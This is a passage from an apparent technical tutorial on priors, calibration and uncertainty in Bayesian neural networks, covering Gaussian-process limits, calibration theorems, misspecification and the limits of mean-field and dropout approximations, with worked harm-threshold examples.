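The tutorial *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Model Construction* illustrates the idea with a straight line, $f(x)=w_0+w_1x$, whose two weights each have a standard normal prior. Each draw of the two weights gives one line. The standard deviation of $f(x)$ over many such draws is $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, which is 1 at $x=0$ and about 10 at $x=10$. The values at $x=10$ and $x=20$ have a correlation of 0.999, so knowing the first nearly determines the second. Every function under this prior is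 a straight line, so no amount of data can lead the model to a curved one. In the tutorial, "support" means the set of functions that are possible under a prior, and "inductive bias" means how likely each of them is.

For a neural network, we likewise draw every weight at random and run a range of inputs through the network, and the outputs trace one random function. For example, a network might have one input, no biases (constants added to the weighted sums) and 1,000 hidden units, with a standard normal prior on every weight. Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At $x=1$ the output has a variance of 500, or a standard deviation of about 22. A classifier converts this output into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is already above 0.99 at $z=4.6$. About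 84% of the random networks therefore give a probability above 0.99 or below 0.01 before any training. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the same weight prior gives a standard deviation of only 2.2.

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov show the effect in a 20-layer image classifier. When they drew the weights from a prior with variance 10, the network favoured a single class across the whole CIFAR-10 test set. They also report that training data quickly corrected the scale of the outputs and that a smaller prior variance avoids the problem. They measured the correction on images like those in the training set, so it is reassuring only for such images.

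Away from the training data, the choice of variance can matter much more. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to fit one network to a one-dimensional dataset under two normal weight priors. Only one prior divided the variance by the layer's width. Both priors led to good fits but vastly different uncertainties. Alberts and Bilionis (2026) write in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* that the usual normal prior rarely constrains the functions in a meaningful way.

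### Why wide networks approach Gaussian processes

In the 1990s Radford Neal found a case in which the function-space prior has a simple form. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, restate the argument. Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j\,h_j(x)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight that connects it to the network's output. Under the prior, all the weights are independent with mean zero, the $v_j$ have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the bias $b$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing by $N$ keeps the total variance from growing with the width. The sum then consists of many independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution as $N$ grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly normal, so the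 limiting distribution over functions is a Gaussian process.

A Gaussian process with mean zero is completely determined by its kernel $K(x,x')$, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. For this network the kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x)\,h(x')\bigr]$$

where the expectation is over the random weights of one hidden unit.

For a deep network, Lee and colleagues repeat the argument layer by layer. Each layer receives functions drawn from the Gaussian process of the layer before. With $d$ inputs and a nonlinear function $\phi$, the recursion is

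$$K^0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d},\qquad K^{l}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\bigr]$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the jointly normal values at $x$ and $x'$ with the covariances that $K^{l-1}$ gives. A computer can therefore calculate the prior of an infinitely wide deep network without drawing a single weight. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, while Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, let them grow at the same time. Later work, which Arbel and colleagues review, found similar limits for convolutional, recurrent and residual networks and for networks with attention layers.

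The recursion also shows how strongly depth affects the prior. For ReLU units with a weight variance of 2 and no biases, the correlation $\rho$ between the function's values at two inputs changes from layer to layer by

$$\rho_{l}=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi},\qquad \theta=\arccos\rho_{l-1}$$

Two unrelated inputs, whose vectors are at right angles, have $\rho_0=0$. The correlation between their outputs is 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. Learning the exact output at one input removes a share $\rho^2$ of the variance at the other, which is 10% for one hidden layer and 76% for ten. Few people who put a normal prior on the weights of a ten-layer network would expect one observation to reduce the variance at an unrelated input so much.

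Lee and colleagues explain that as a ReLU network gets deeper, the correlation between its outputs for any two inputs tends to 1. In deep networks that use the S-shaped tanh function, even very different inputs end up with similar outputs if the bias variance dominates, while similar inputs end up with less similar outputs if the weight variance dominates. Accuracy was best near the boundary between these two regimes.

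### A ReLU prior and a stationary prior

In a wide ReLU network with one input, no biases and a weight variance of 2, the recursion starts at $K^0(x,x)=2x^2$. The ReLU halves the average square of its input and the weight variance doubles it again, so the variance is $2x^2$ at every depth. The standard deviation is $\sqrt2\,|x|$, which is about 1.4 at $x=1$ and 14 at $x=10$. With a weight variance of 3, the variance would grow by half at each layer, and 20 layers would multiply the standard deviation by 58.

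A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. The most common one is the squared exponential, also called the RBF kernel:

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the prior standard deviation at every input, and $\ell$ is the distance over which the function's values stay correlated. If $s^2=2$, the two priors have the same spread at $x=1$. At $x=10$, the stationary prior still has a standard deviation of 1.4.

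After the sigmoid, both priors average to a probability of 0.5 at every input, because positive and negative outputs are equally likely. However, individual functions drawn from the two priors differ greatly far from the origin. At $x=1$, about 0.1% of the draws from either prior give a probability above 0.99 or below 0.01. At $x=10$, the figure is still 0.1% for the stationary prior but 75% for the ReLU prior.

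### How training data reduce the spread

For measurements with normal noise, the posterior of a Gaussian process has an exact formula. The values at the training inputs $X$ and at a new input $x_*$ are jointly normal under the prior, as *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets out for one hidden layer, and conditioning on the training data gives the variance

$$V(x_*)=K(x_*,x_*)-K(x_*,X)\bigl[K(X,X)+\sigma_\epsilon^2I\bigr]^{-1}K(X,x_*)$$

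The first term is the prior variance at the new input. The second is the reduction due to the data, which is large if the new input is strongly correlated with the training inputs. The noise variance is $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The measured outcomes do not appear in the formula for the variance. Two measurements at almost the same input reduce the variance by the same amount whether they agree or contradict each other, unless the outcomes are used to readjust the kernel or the noise level. Once those are fixed, the kernel and the locations of the training inputs determine where the uncertainty is high. In classification, the outcomes do have some effect because the noise is not normal.

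Suppose the only data point is a measurement at $x=1$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the standard deviation of the function before and after that measurement, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and for the stationary kernel with $s^2=2$ and $\ell=1$.

| Input | ReLU, before | ReLU, after | Stationary, before | Stationary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
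| $x=2$ | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| $x=10$ | 14 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| $x=-10$ | 14 | 14 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without biases, every function that this ReLU network can represent is a straight line on each side of zero. One measurement fixes the slope to the right of zero to within about 0.1, which fixes the value at $x=10$ to within about 1.0. Before the measurement, the ReLU model had ten times the spread of the stationary model at that input, but afterwards it has less. If the measured value is 1, the ReLU model predicts 9.95 at $x=10$, give or take 1.0, and the stationary model predicts 0, give or take 1.4. The ReLU model is right if the quantity grows in proportion to $x$, but the data don't show whether it does.

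D'Angelo and Henning show that, for a stationary kernel, the posterior variance at an input is roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the training inputs cover the area around it. This makes the variance well suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. They found no such relationship for ReLU networks, whose prior variance is not constant and whose kernel does not act as a measure of distance. When the training inputs formed two clusters in a plane, the stationary model's uncertainty was low only near the clusters, while the uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network matched the clusters' locations poorly.

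They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits. The highest uncertainty for a test digit was much higher than the lowest for a clothing photograph. Comparing these extremes shows that the ranges overlap, but not how often the detector would fail. A stationary kernel is not an easy fix for images, because D'Angelo and Henning expect its link to data density to deteriorate massively when the input has many dimensions.

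### Far from the data, after the sigmoid

A finite ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. Scaling up an input eventually moves it into an outermost region, where the output changes at a constant rate as the scaling continues. This is why a single network's confidence approaches certainty there, as in the result by Hein and colleagues mentioned earlier.

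Averaging over a posterior weakens the effect. If the outputs at $x$ have a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average of the sigmoid is approximately

$$p(y=1\mid x)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) apply this formula far from the data in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. As an input is scaled up by a factor $\alpha$, the mean grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the variance in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so the fraction approaches a constant and the confidence approaches a limit below 1. They prove this for two classes and a normal distribution over the weights, and the result holds even when only the last layer is treated as uncertain.

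The constant can still be close to 1. Suppose the slope in some direction has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so that $m=2\alpha$ and $v=\alpha^2$. The confidence is 0.84 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.96 at $\alpha=10$, and it stays at 0.96 beyond that. A single network with a slope of 2 would give 0.999999998 at $\alpha=10$.

For rare harms, the approximation can change the decision. Very far out, the sigmoid is nearly a step from 0 to 1, so the exact average tends to the posterior probability that the slope is positive. If the network estimates the probability of harm and the slope's mean is 3.5 standard deviations below zero, the exact limit is 0.0002 and the approximate one is 0.004. With the threshold of 0.001 from the earlier examples, a system that uses the approximation stops, while one that uses the exact average acts on every input that far out in that direction, even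 one completely unlike the training data.

A larger prior variance lowers this confidence far from the training data. However, Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, making the model underconfident there.

The same three researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, proposed a remedy in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They add a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The variance then outgrows the square of the mean, so the probability tends to 0.5, or to equal probabilities if there are more than two classes. In the example, an extra variance of $\alpha^3$ lowers the confidence to 0.72 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.58 at $\alpha=100$. The method requires no retraining and leaves the mean output unchanged.

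They attribute the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. Adding width alone does not fix this, since the variance of the infinitely wide network above, $2x^2$, also grows only quadratically. The cubic growth arises because their construction spreads the bends of infinitely many units over the whole input space, so new bends keep appearing however far out the input is. A harm probability of 0.5 on distant inputs makes a cautious system stop, but it is not evidence that harm happens half the time there.

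### The dispute over architecture as a prior

Wilson and Izmailov argue that Bayesian networks can work despite these odd consequences of normal weight priors, because a weight prior has meaning only in combination with an architecture. With a suitable architecture, even a vague prior over weights gives a useful distribution over functions. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across an entire image, so it responds to a shape in a similar way wherever the shape appears. In their terms, a good model has wide support, meaning that it can represent almost any function, and an inductive bias towards the functions that occur in practice.

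They drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and ran images of handwritten digits through it. For every prior variance they tried, the untrained network's outputs for two images of the same digit were more strongly correlated than those for images of different digits. They also cite a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a simple classifier reached 54% accuracy on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 and 71% after an untrained convolutional network had processed the images.

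A prior can support a wide range of functions and still have this bias. Wilson and Izmailov fitted a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel to CIFAR-10. It fitted random training labels perfectly, yet reached 54% test accuracy when trained on the true labels. As they randomised more of the training labels, the probability of those labels under the prior fell. The same happened with a Bayesian neural network, so both priors give more probability to the regular patterns of real data than to noise.

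D'Angelo and Henning reply that a prior can be good for accuracy and bad for recognising unfamiliar inputs. In a thought experiment, they allow only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data identify the correct one, no uncertainty remains, even where the model has seen no examples. In a more realistic test, they fitted data with a repeating pattern, first using a squared exponential kernel and then a periodic one. The periodic kernel halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the training data.

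That low uncertainty is correct if the pattern continues. The danger is that neither the training data nor the test data, which came from the same range, can show whether it stops. Wilson and Izmailov's evidence is similarly limited because it concerns accuracy and fit on ordinary image datasets.

Both positions follow from the formula for the posterior variance. If a new image of a 7 has a prior correlation of 0.9 with a 7 in the training set, one noise-free observation removes 81% of the variance, and the model learns quickly. If an X-ray of a hand has the same prior correlation with a chest X-ray in the training set, the variance for the hand also falls by 81%, even though the training set contains no hands. The LeNet-5 experiment shows that correlations are higher within a class than between classes. A safety case would also need evidence that they are low between familiar and unfamiliar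 inputs. Some methods choose the function-space prior directly, but the ones that D'Angelo and Henning reviewed require the user to specify in advance the region of inputs where the prior should hold.

### Where finite networks differ

The prior over functions is exactly a Gaussian process only at infinite width. In a finite network, as Arbel and colleagues explain, the hidden units are dependent on one another, which makes the prior over functions hard to write down. For one wide hidden layer, the departure from a normal distribution is inversely proportional to the width. Depth increases it, because extreme values become more common in deeper layers.

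The difference can be large when each layer has only one unit. With two such layers, no nonlinearity and standard normal weights, the output at $x=1$ is the product of the two weights, which has a variance of 1. It exceeds 4 in absolute value in about 0.65% of draws, compared with 0.006% for a normal distribution with the same variance. An estimate of rare harms that relies on the Gaussian limit could therefore be far off for a deep and narrow network.

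The infinite-width limit often approximates moderately wide networks well. Matthews and colleagues compared the predictions of finite Bayesian networks with those of Gaussian processes and found very close agreement in some cases. D'Angelo and Henning ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on finite versions of their networks and found similar patterns of uncertainty at moderate widths. Their problems were low-dimensional, so the result may not hold for large image models.

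Lee and colleagues compared infinitely wide networks with ordinary trained ones. On 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ReLU Gaussian process reached 55.7% accuracy and the best finite ReLU network 53.1%, and wider finite networks came closer to the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's predicted errors also correlated strongly with its actual errors on test images. This supports using the variance to rank familiar cases, but does not show that the variance values are correct. The comparison used fully connected finite networks with a single value for each weight, so it does not test how well a finite Bayesian posterior matches the infinite-width limit.

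The biggest difference may be that a finite network can adapt its hidden layers to the data, and so change which inputs it treats as similar, whereas the kernel of an infinitely wide network is fixed before training. Arbel and colleagues report that finite convolutional networks have outperformed their fixed-kernel counterparts, probably for this reason. They also cite 2020 work by Adlam and colleagues in which the infinite network was better calibrated than the finite one.

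The standard limit also makes every weight in a hidden layer vanishingly small, so no single unit represents a recognisable feature. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (Carter and Sell, 2025) uses a different prior, in which a weight's variance decreases with its unit's position in the layer. The first units keep sizeable weights even at infinite width, so they can still represent distinct features.

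## Theory: when Bayesian estimates are sure to be calibrated

Whether a Bayesian neural network's probabilities are calibrated depends on how its prior over functions relates to the true function. Its predictions are provably calibrated on average if the true function is a random draw from the prior, the outcomes follow the likelihood, and the computer averages over the exact posterior.

### The average over possible worlds

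Let $\hat p=P(Y=1\mid x,D)$ be the posterior predictive probability of an event, given input $x$ and training data $D$. Many combinations of inputs and datasets lead to the same value of $\hat p$. Averaging over all of them gives

$$P(Y=1\mid\hat p=p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(Y=1\mid x,D)\,\big|\,\hat p=p\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[\hat p\mid\hat p=p]=p$$

The middle step of the proof assumes that the prior and the likelihood describe how functions and outcomes really arise, because Bayes' rule gives the event's actual conditional probability only if they do. Under that assumption, the proof works whatever the prior is and however much data there is.

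A similar argument covers intervals. Stan's *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page from the guide to a widely used statistics program, describes a simulation that draws a parameter from the prior, generates data with it, and then samples from the posterior for those data. The original parameter is also a draw from that posterior, so when it is ranked among nine posterior samples, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. A 90% interval therefore contains it in 90% of simulations. Programmers can use this to check their software for errors, but passing the check doesn't show that the intervals are calibrated on real data, because the simulated data follow the model by design.

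The average in the proof is over all the worlds that the prior allows, but a safety decision takes place in only one of them. Suppose that a class of actions never causes harm in nine worlds out of ten, and causes harm with a frequency of 0.005 in the tenth. Before any data arrive, the predicted probability of harm is 0.0005, which is correct on average, although the true frequency in any given world is either 0 or 0.005. If stopping has a loss of 1 and harm has a loss of 1,000, the system acts whenever the predicted probability is below 0.001, so it acts here. Its expected loss per action is 0.5 averaged over all worlds, but 5 in the harmful world.

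### Dawid's theorem

A stronger result applies to forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers someone who gives a probability of rain each day, using everything known so far. A tester picks a subset of days by any rule that does not use the outcome of the day in question. After $k$ days, let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast on the selected days and $p_k$ the share of them on which it rained. If the number of selected days grows without limit, then

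$$p_k-\pi_k\to 0\quad\text{with probability one}$$

Given the past, each forecast error has an expected value of zero, like the gain from a fair bet. The average error therefore tends to zero, even if the days are not independent or alike. This still holds if the tester selects only the days with forecasts near 30%, or only Mondays after a storm.

However, "probability one" in the theorem is the forecaster's own probability. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are consistent, so the theorem applies, and the person is certain of being calibrated until the weather proves otherwise. Dawid found this troubling. If 80% of observed temperatures have exceeded the forecaster's medians, consistency still requires the forecaster to give the next one a 50% chance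 of exceeding its median. He thought the problem harmless for a constructed statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users modify or discard it when it doesn't match reality.

No prior guarantees calibrated forecasts in every possible world. For any given forecaster, Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, constructs a process for which the forecasts are miscalibrated. Whenever the forecast is $x\le 0.5$, the true probability is $x+0.5$, and whenever the forecast is higher, the true probability is $1-x$. A harm forecast with probability 0.001 then happens 50.1% of the time. Few real processes depend on the forecast in this way.

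According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a consistent forecaster who learns all earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated, while one who does not learn them expects this only under further conditions. For example, in the harmful one of the ten worlds, a system that updates on outcomes acts about 200 times on average before the first harm. That harm rules out the harmless worlds, so the estimate jumps to 0.005 and the system stops. A network whose weights stay fixed after training keeps returning 0.0005, so it keeps acting and causes about 500 harms in 100,000 actions. In practice, feedback comes only from allowed actions, because nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have caused harm.

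### One fixed truth

Some guarantees hold in a single world. Dawid shows that Bayesian forecasts will be calibrated in the long run if the true process belongs to a model with finitely many parameters, the data can identify those parameters, and the prior rules out none of their values. But good calibration does not show that the model is right. Suppose harm occurs in 1 case in 1,000 overall but in 1 case in 10 immediately after another harm. A model that treats the cases as independent will eventually forecast 0.001 for every case. It looks calibrated because that matches the overall rate, but its forecasts immediately after a harm are a hundred times too low.

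The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the classical result for parameters with a fixed true value. Under the theorem, the posterior of a parameter given a large sample is approximately normal and does not depend on the particular prior (Fischer, 2025, *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*). In a smooth model with finitely many parameters, a 95% posterior region therefore contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples (Freedman, 1999, *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*).

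For example, take one unknown quantity with a standard normal prior, and measurements with a noise standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often the 95% posterior interval contains the true value.

| Measurements | Coverage if the true value is 0 | Coverage if the true value is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 41% |
| 10 | 96% | 86% |
| 100 | 95% | 94% |

With one measurement, the coverage is 95% only on average over true values drawn from the prior. A true value of 3, which is unlikely under the prior, is covered less than half the time. With 100 measurements, the prior has little effect.

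A function has infinitely many degrees of freedom, and there the theorem breaks down. Freedman describes the unknown function by an endless list of coefficients $\beta_1,\beta_2,\dots$ and observes each with noise of variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. The prior for $\beta_i$ is normal with mean zero and a variance that shrinks along the list, for instance $1/i^2$. The posterior mean of $\beta_i$ is then the observed value multiplied by

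$$\frac{n}{n+i^2}$$

If $n=10{,}000$, the data get almost full weight in estimating the first coefficient, half in estimating the hundredth and 1% in estimating the thousandth. Suppose each true coefficient is three prior standard deviations from zero. The 95% interval for the first coefficient then has close to the right coverage, but the interval for the thousandth almost never contains the true value. With more data, the same failure still occurs, but at later coefficients.

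Even functions that do come from the prior cause trouble. Freedman studies the total squared distance $T$ between the true coefficients and their posterior means. Under the posterior, $T$ has mean $C_n$ and variance $D_n$. For a fixed function it behaves like

$$T=C_n+\sqrt{F_n}\,U_n+\sqrt{G_n}\,V_n,\qquad F_n+G_n\approx D_n$$

Here $V_n$ is random because of the noise, but $U_n$ is an offset that depends only on the true function and the sample size. Part of the posterior's random variation is therefore a fixed bias for a given true function and sample size. With prior variance $1/i^2$, Freedman's formulas give $F_n = D_n/8$. A region with 95% posterior probability then contains the true function about 96% of the time if $U_n$ is 0, 84% if it is 2, and 45% if it is 5.

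For almost every function drawn from the prior, the offset exceeds any given limit at some sample sizes. This agrees with *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, where Cox (1993) found that, for noisy measurements of a smooth function, coverage tends to be above its stated level but falls below any given positive level at infinitely many sample sizes. In Freedman's model, failures this bad are rare at any one sample size, since the offset has a standard normal distribution across functions and exceeds 2 for only about 2% of them. A true function unlike the prior is the more serious risk.

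Freedman extends the warning to models with a large but finite number of parameters, where the data outweigh the prior only if the sample is large relative to that number. Many neural networks have more weights than training examples. He advises that anyone who needs a particular coverage in such a model has to compute it.

### A wrong model

So far we have assumed that the model allows the true function. If it doesn't, more data can make the posterior certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a model considers only two harm rates, 0.0001 and 0.01, and the true rate is 0.002. In a million trials, the expected number of harms is 100 at the lower rate and 10,000 at the higher one, but about 2,000 occur. The likelihood favours the lower rate whenever there are fewer than about 2,156 harms, so the posterior ends up almost entirely on 0.0001, which is a twentieth of the true rate. A system that acts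 whenever the estimated harm rate is below 0.001 would then carry out every action.

Here the posterior at least settles on the candidate closest to the truth, as measured by the expected log score. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case where it may not. Each data point begins with a coin toss. On heads, the input $X$ is a random number between −1 and 1 and the outcome $Y$ is pure noise around zero. On tails, both are zero. The best curve is therefore a flat line at zero. The model includes this line, along with polynomials of degree up to 50, and the prior gives the simple models substantial weight. The model is wrong only in assuming the same amount of noise at every input.

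After 100 data points, the posterior mean was a wavy curve with large errors. The points at zero caused this, even though they lay exactly on the correct line. Ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well when those points were removed, or when the data had equal noise everywhere.

A single curve in the model must have the same noise level at every $X$. Averaging many curves that agree at $X=0$ and disagree elsewhere gives a prediction that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which resembles the true pattern of noise. The average can therefore have a better log score than the best single curve, an effect that Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. Because Bayesian updating favors a better log score for the average, the posterior can keep its weight on curves that are individually poor.

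In their main experiment, only 4 of 50 input variables affected the outcome, and half the data points were again exact zeros. The model underestimated its own squared error until the sample size was large, and the problem lasted even longer with 100 variables. At about 90 data points, the average had beaten the best single model by a margin that would have a probability below one in ten trillion if the model and prior were right. Such a margin would be an excellent warning that the model or prior is wrong, but measuring it requires knowing the best single model, which the researchers knew only because they had generated the data.

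Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)^{\eta}\,p(w)$$

A lower $\eta$ gives the data less weight relative to the prior. To choose $\eta$, the SafeBayes algorithm tries several values and, for each one, predicts each data point from the earlier ones. It scores single random draws from the posterior instead of their average, because the average can predict well even when some draws predict poorly. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4 and predicted well. It also did nearly as well as ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was correct.

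Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose their example "evilly", and their evidence for permanent failure is experimental, not a proof. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) later proved that a suitable learning rate makes the posterior concentrate on the best available approximation for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. This holds even when the noise is badly misspecified, as long as extreme outcomes are rare enough. No learning rate helps in the example with two harm rates, because neither candidate is adequate. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplement that the method cannot handle some kinds of misspecification.

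### Uncertainty between clusters of data

The third condition for calibration is averaging over the exact posterior, which is infeasible for networks of realistic size. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that two popular approximations can miss the uncertainty in the gap between two groups of training inputs.

Their first theorem concerns mean-field inference in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Let $p$ and $q$ be two inputs on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and let $r$ lie between them and closer to the origin than either. Then the variances of the network's output satisfy

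$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

The same bound holds on lines that cross a coordinate plane at a right angle. The second theorem, which covers Monte Carlo dropout without dropout on the inputs, is stricter. It limits the variance at any point between two inputs to the larger of the variances at those inputs.

The proof relies on the fact that both approximations treat the output weights as independent. For fixed first-layer weights, the output variance is

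$$\sum_i\mathrm{Var}[v_i]\,h_i(x)^2+\mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $i$, $v_i$ its outgoing weight and $b$ the output bias. Each $h_i(x)^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so the sum can't form a hump between two low points. In the exact posterior the weights $v_i$ are correlated, which adds terms that can be negative, and these make a hump possible. A better optimiser or a different prior would not help, because the limit applies to every distribution of this form.

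Losing the uncertainty between clusters of data can change a decision. Suppose a system acts only if the average probability of harm is below 0.001, and a sigmoid function turns a network's output into that probability. If the output's standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of familiar actions, mean-field inference allows a standard deviation of at most 0.14 between them. With a mean output of −8 in the gap, the harm probability is about 0.0003 and the system acts. If the exact posterior has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3, the average harm probability is 0.012 and the system would not act.

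Foong and colleagues checked that the exact posterior behaves differently from mean-field inference and dropout. On data with two clusters, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the corresponding infinitely wide network gave nearly identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them.

In theory, a second hidden layer removes this limit. A third theorem shows that both approximations can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired if the network is wide enough. One hidden unit can set the mean and another the variance. For dropout, this again requires that no inputs be dropped.

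But training is not guaranteed to find such a solution. In tests with several hidden layers, the standard deviation in the gap was often about ten times too small, and adding more layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started training from weight distributions that already gave the right uncertainty, the optimiser moved away from them. This suggests that the usual training objective causes at least part of the problem.

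They also tested whether the uncertainty was useful for choosing data. They started each method with 5 examples from a 14-dimensional dataset about ship engines, then 50 times added the label of the example for which that method's variance was highest. The table shows the final test errors for networks with one and four hidden layers. Always predicting the average outcome would give an error of about 1.

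| Method | One layer, chosen | One layer, random | Four layers, chosen | Four layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Networks with one hidden layer that used mean-field inference or dropout did far worse when trained on the examples they were most uncertain about than when trained on random ones, although the same strategy cut the infinitely wide network's error by two thirds. Mean-field inference selected no examples from the clusters near the origin, which lie between the others. A system that asks a person about its most uncertain cases could waste its questions in the same way.

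### Too much variance near the data

In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that mean-field inference, which has a reputation for overconfidence, can also be underconfident. They study Bayesian linear regression with a known noise level and the same prior variance for every weight. In this setting, the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact predictive variance.

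An example with two weights shows why. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1, and there are 100 measurements with a noise variance of 1, half at the input (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1). These measurements determine the sum of the weights accurately but give no information about their difference.

| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.010 | 0.020 | 1.99 |
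| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.020 | 0.01 |

Mean-field inference can't represent a posterior in which the sum of two weights is certain but their difference is not, so it fits a narrow bell curve to each weight. The predicted variance is then about twice the exact one in the direction where the data lie and about a hundred times too small in the other direction. These two ratios of predicted to exact variance average exactly 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that this always holds over the principal directions of the exact posterior, so overconfidence in some directions requires underconfidence in others.

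With many weights, the excess can be extreme. For example, with 10,000 weights and 100 measurements along a single direction, at inputs of length 1, the exact variance in that direction falls to 1% of its prior value, while the mean-field variance stays at 99%. Odgers and colleagues describe such a case, in which training barely reduces the approximation's uncertainty even at the training inputs.

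This fits what Foong and colleagues saw in networks, where mean-field inference was somewhat underconfident at the clusters and overconfident between them. A test set that resembles the training data shows only the excess variance, and the natural correction is to shrink the variance everywhere. Odgers and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why sharpened or "cold" posteriors often predict better. But shrinking the variance everywhere also worsens the overconfidence away from the training data. In the example with two weights, halving the variance makes the prediction at (1, 1) almost exactly right but leaves the variance at (1, −1) 200 times too small. The theorem covers linear models, so it suggests a mechanism for full networks but doesn't prove that it operates in them.

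### Uncertainty in the last layer only

When only the last layer of a network is Bayesian, the network is a linear model applied to features that the earlier layers compute. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a theorem on ReLU classifiers that also covers such networks. The theorem bounds the confidence far from the data but does not relate it to how often the prediction is right, so it does not establish their conclusion that being "a bit Bayesian" is sufficient for calibrated uncertainty.

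The bound also weakens as the training set grows. Far from the data, the limit depends on how many posterior standard deviations the slope of the output is from zero. Suppose a network estimates the probability of harm and, after 100 training examples, its slope in some direction is one standard deviation below zero. The limiting harm probability is about 0.16, and a cautious system stops. If the estimated slope stays the same and its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, then after 2,500 examples the slope is five standard deviations below zero and the limit is less than one in a million. The system now acts on every input far out in that direction, although none of the 2,400 additional examples came from there.

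Carter and Sell cite studies from 2018 and 2020 that suggested little benefit from making more than one layer uncertain. But a last-layer method depends on the input only through the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers map an unfamiliar action to the same features as a familiar one, both get the same probability and the same uncertainty.

### Networks that grow with their data

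Exact inference poses a different problem when the network is very large. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, study it with a simplified prior that allows only a finite list of settings for the inner layers and keeps the last-layer weights normally distributed. The prediction for each setting then has an exact formula. The full posterior predictive distribution is a weighted average of normal distributions, with more weight on settings that explain the training data better.

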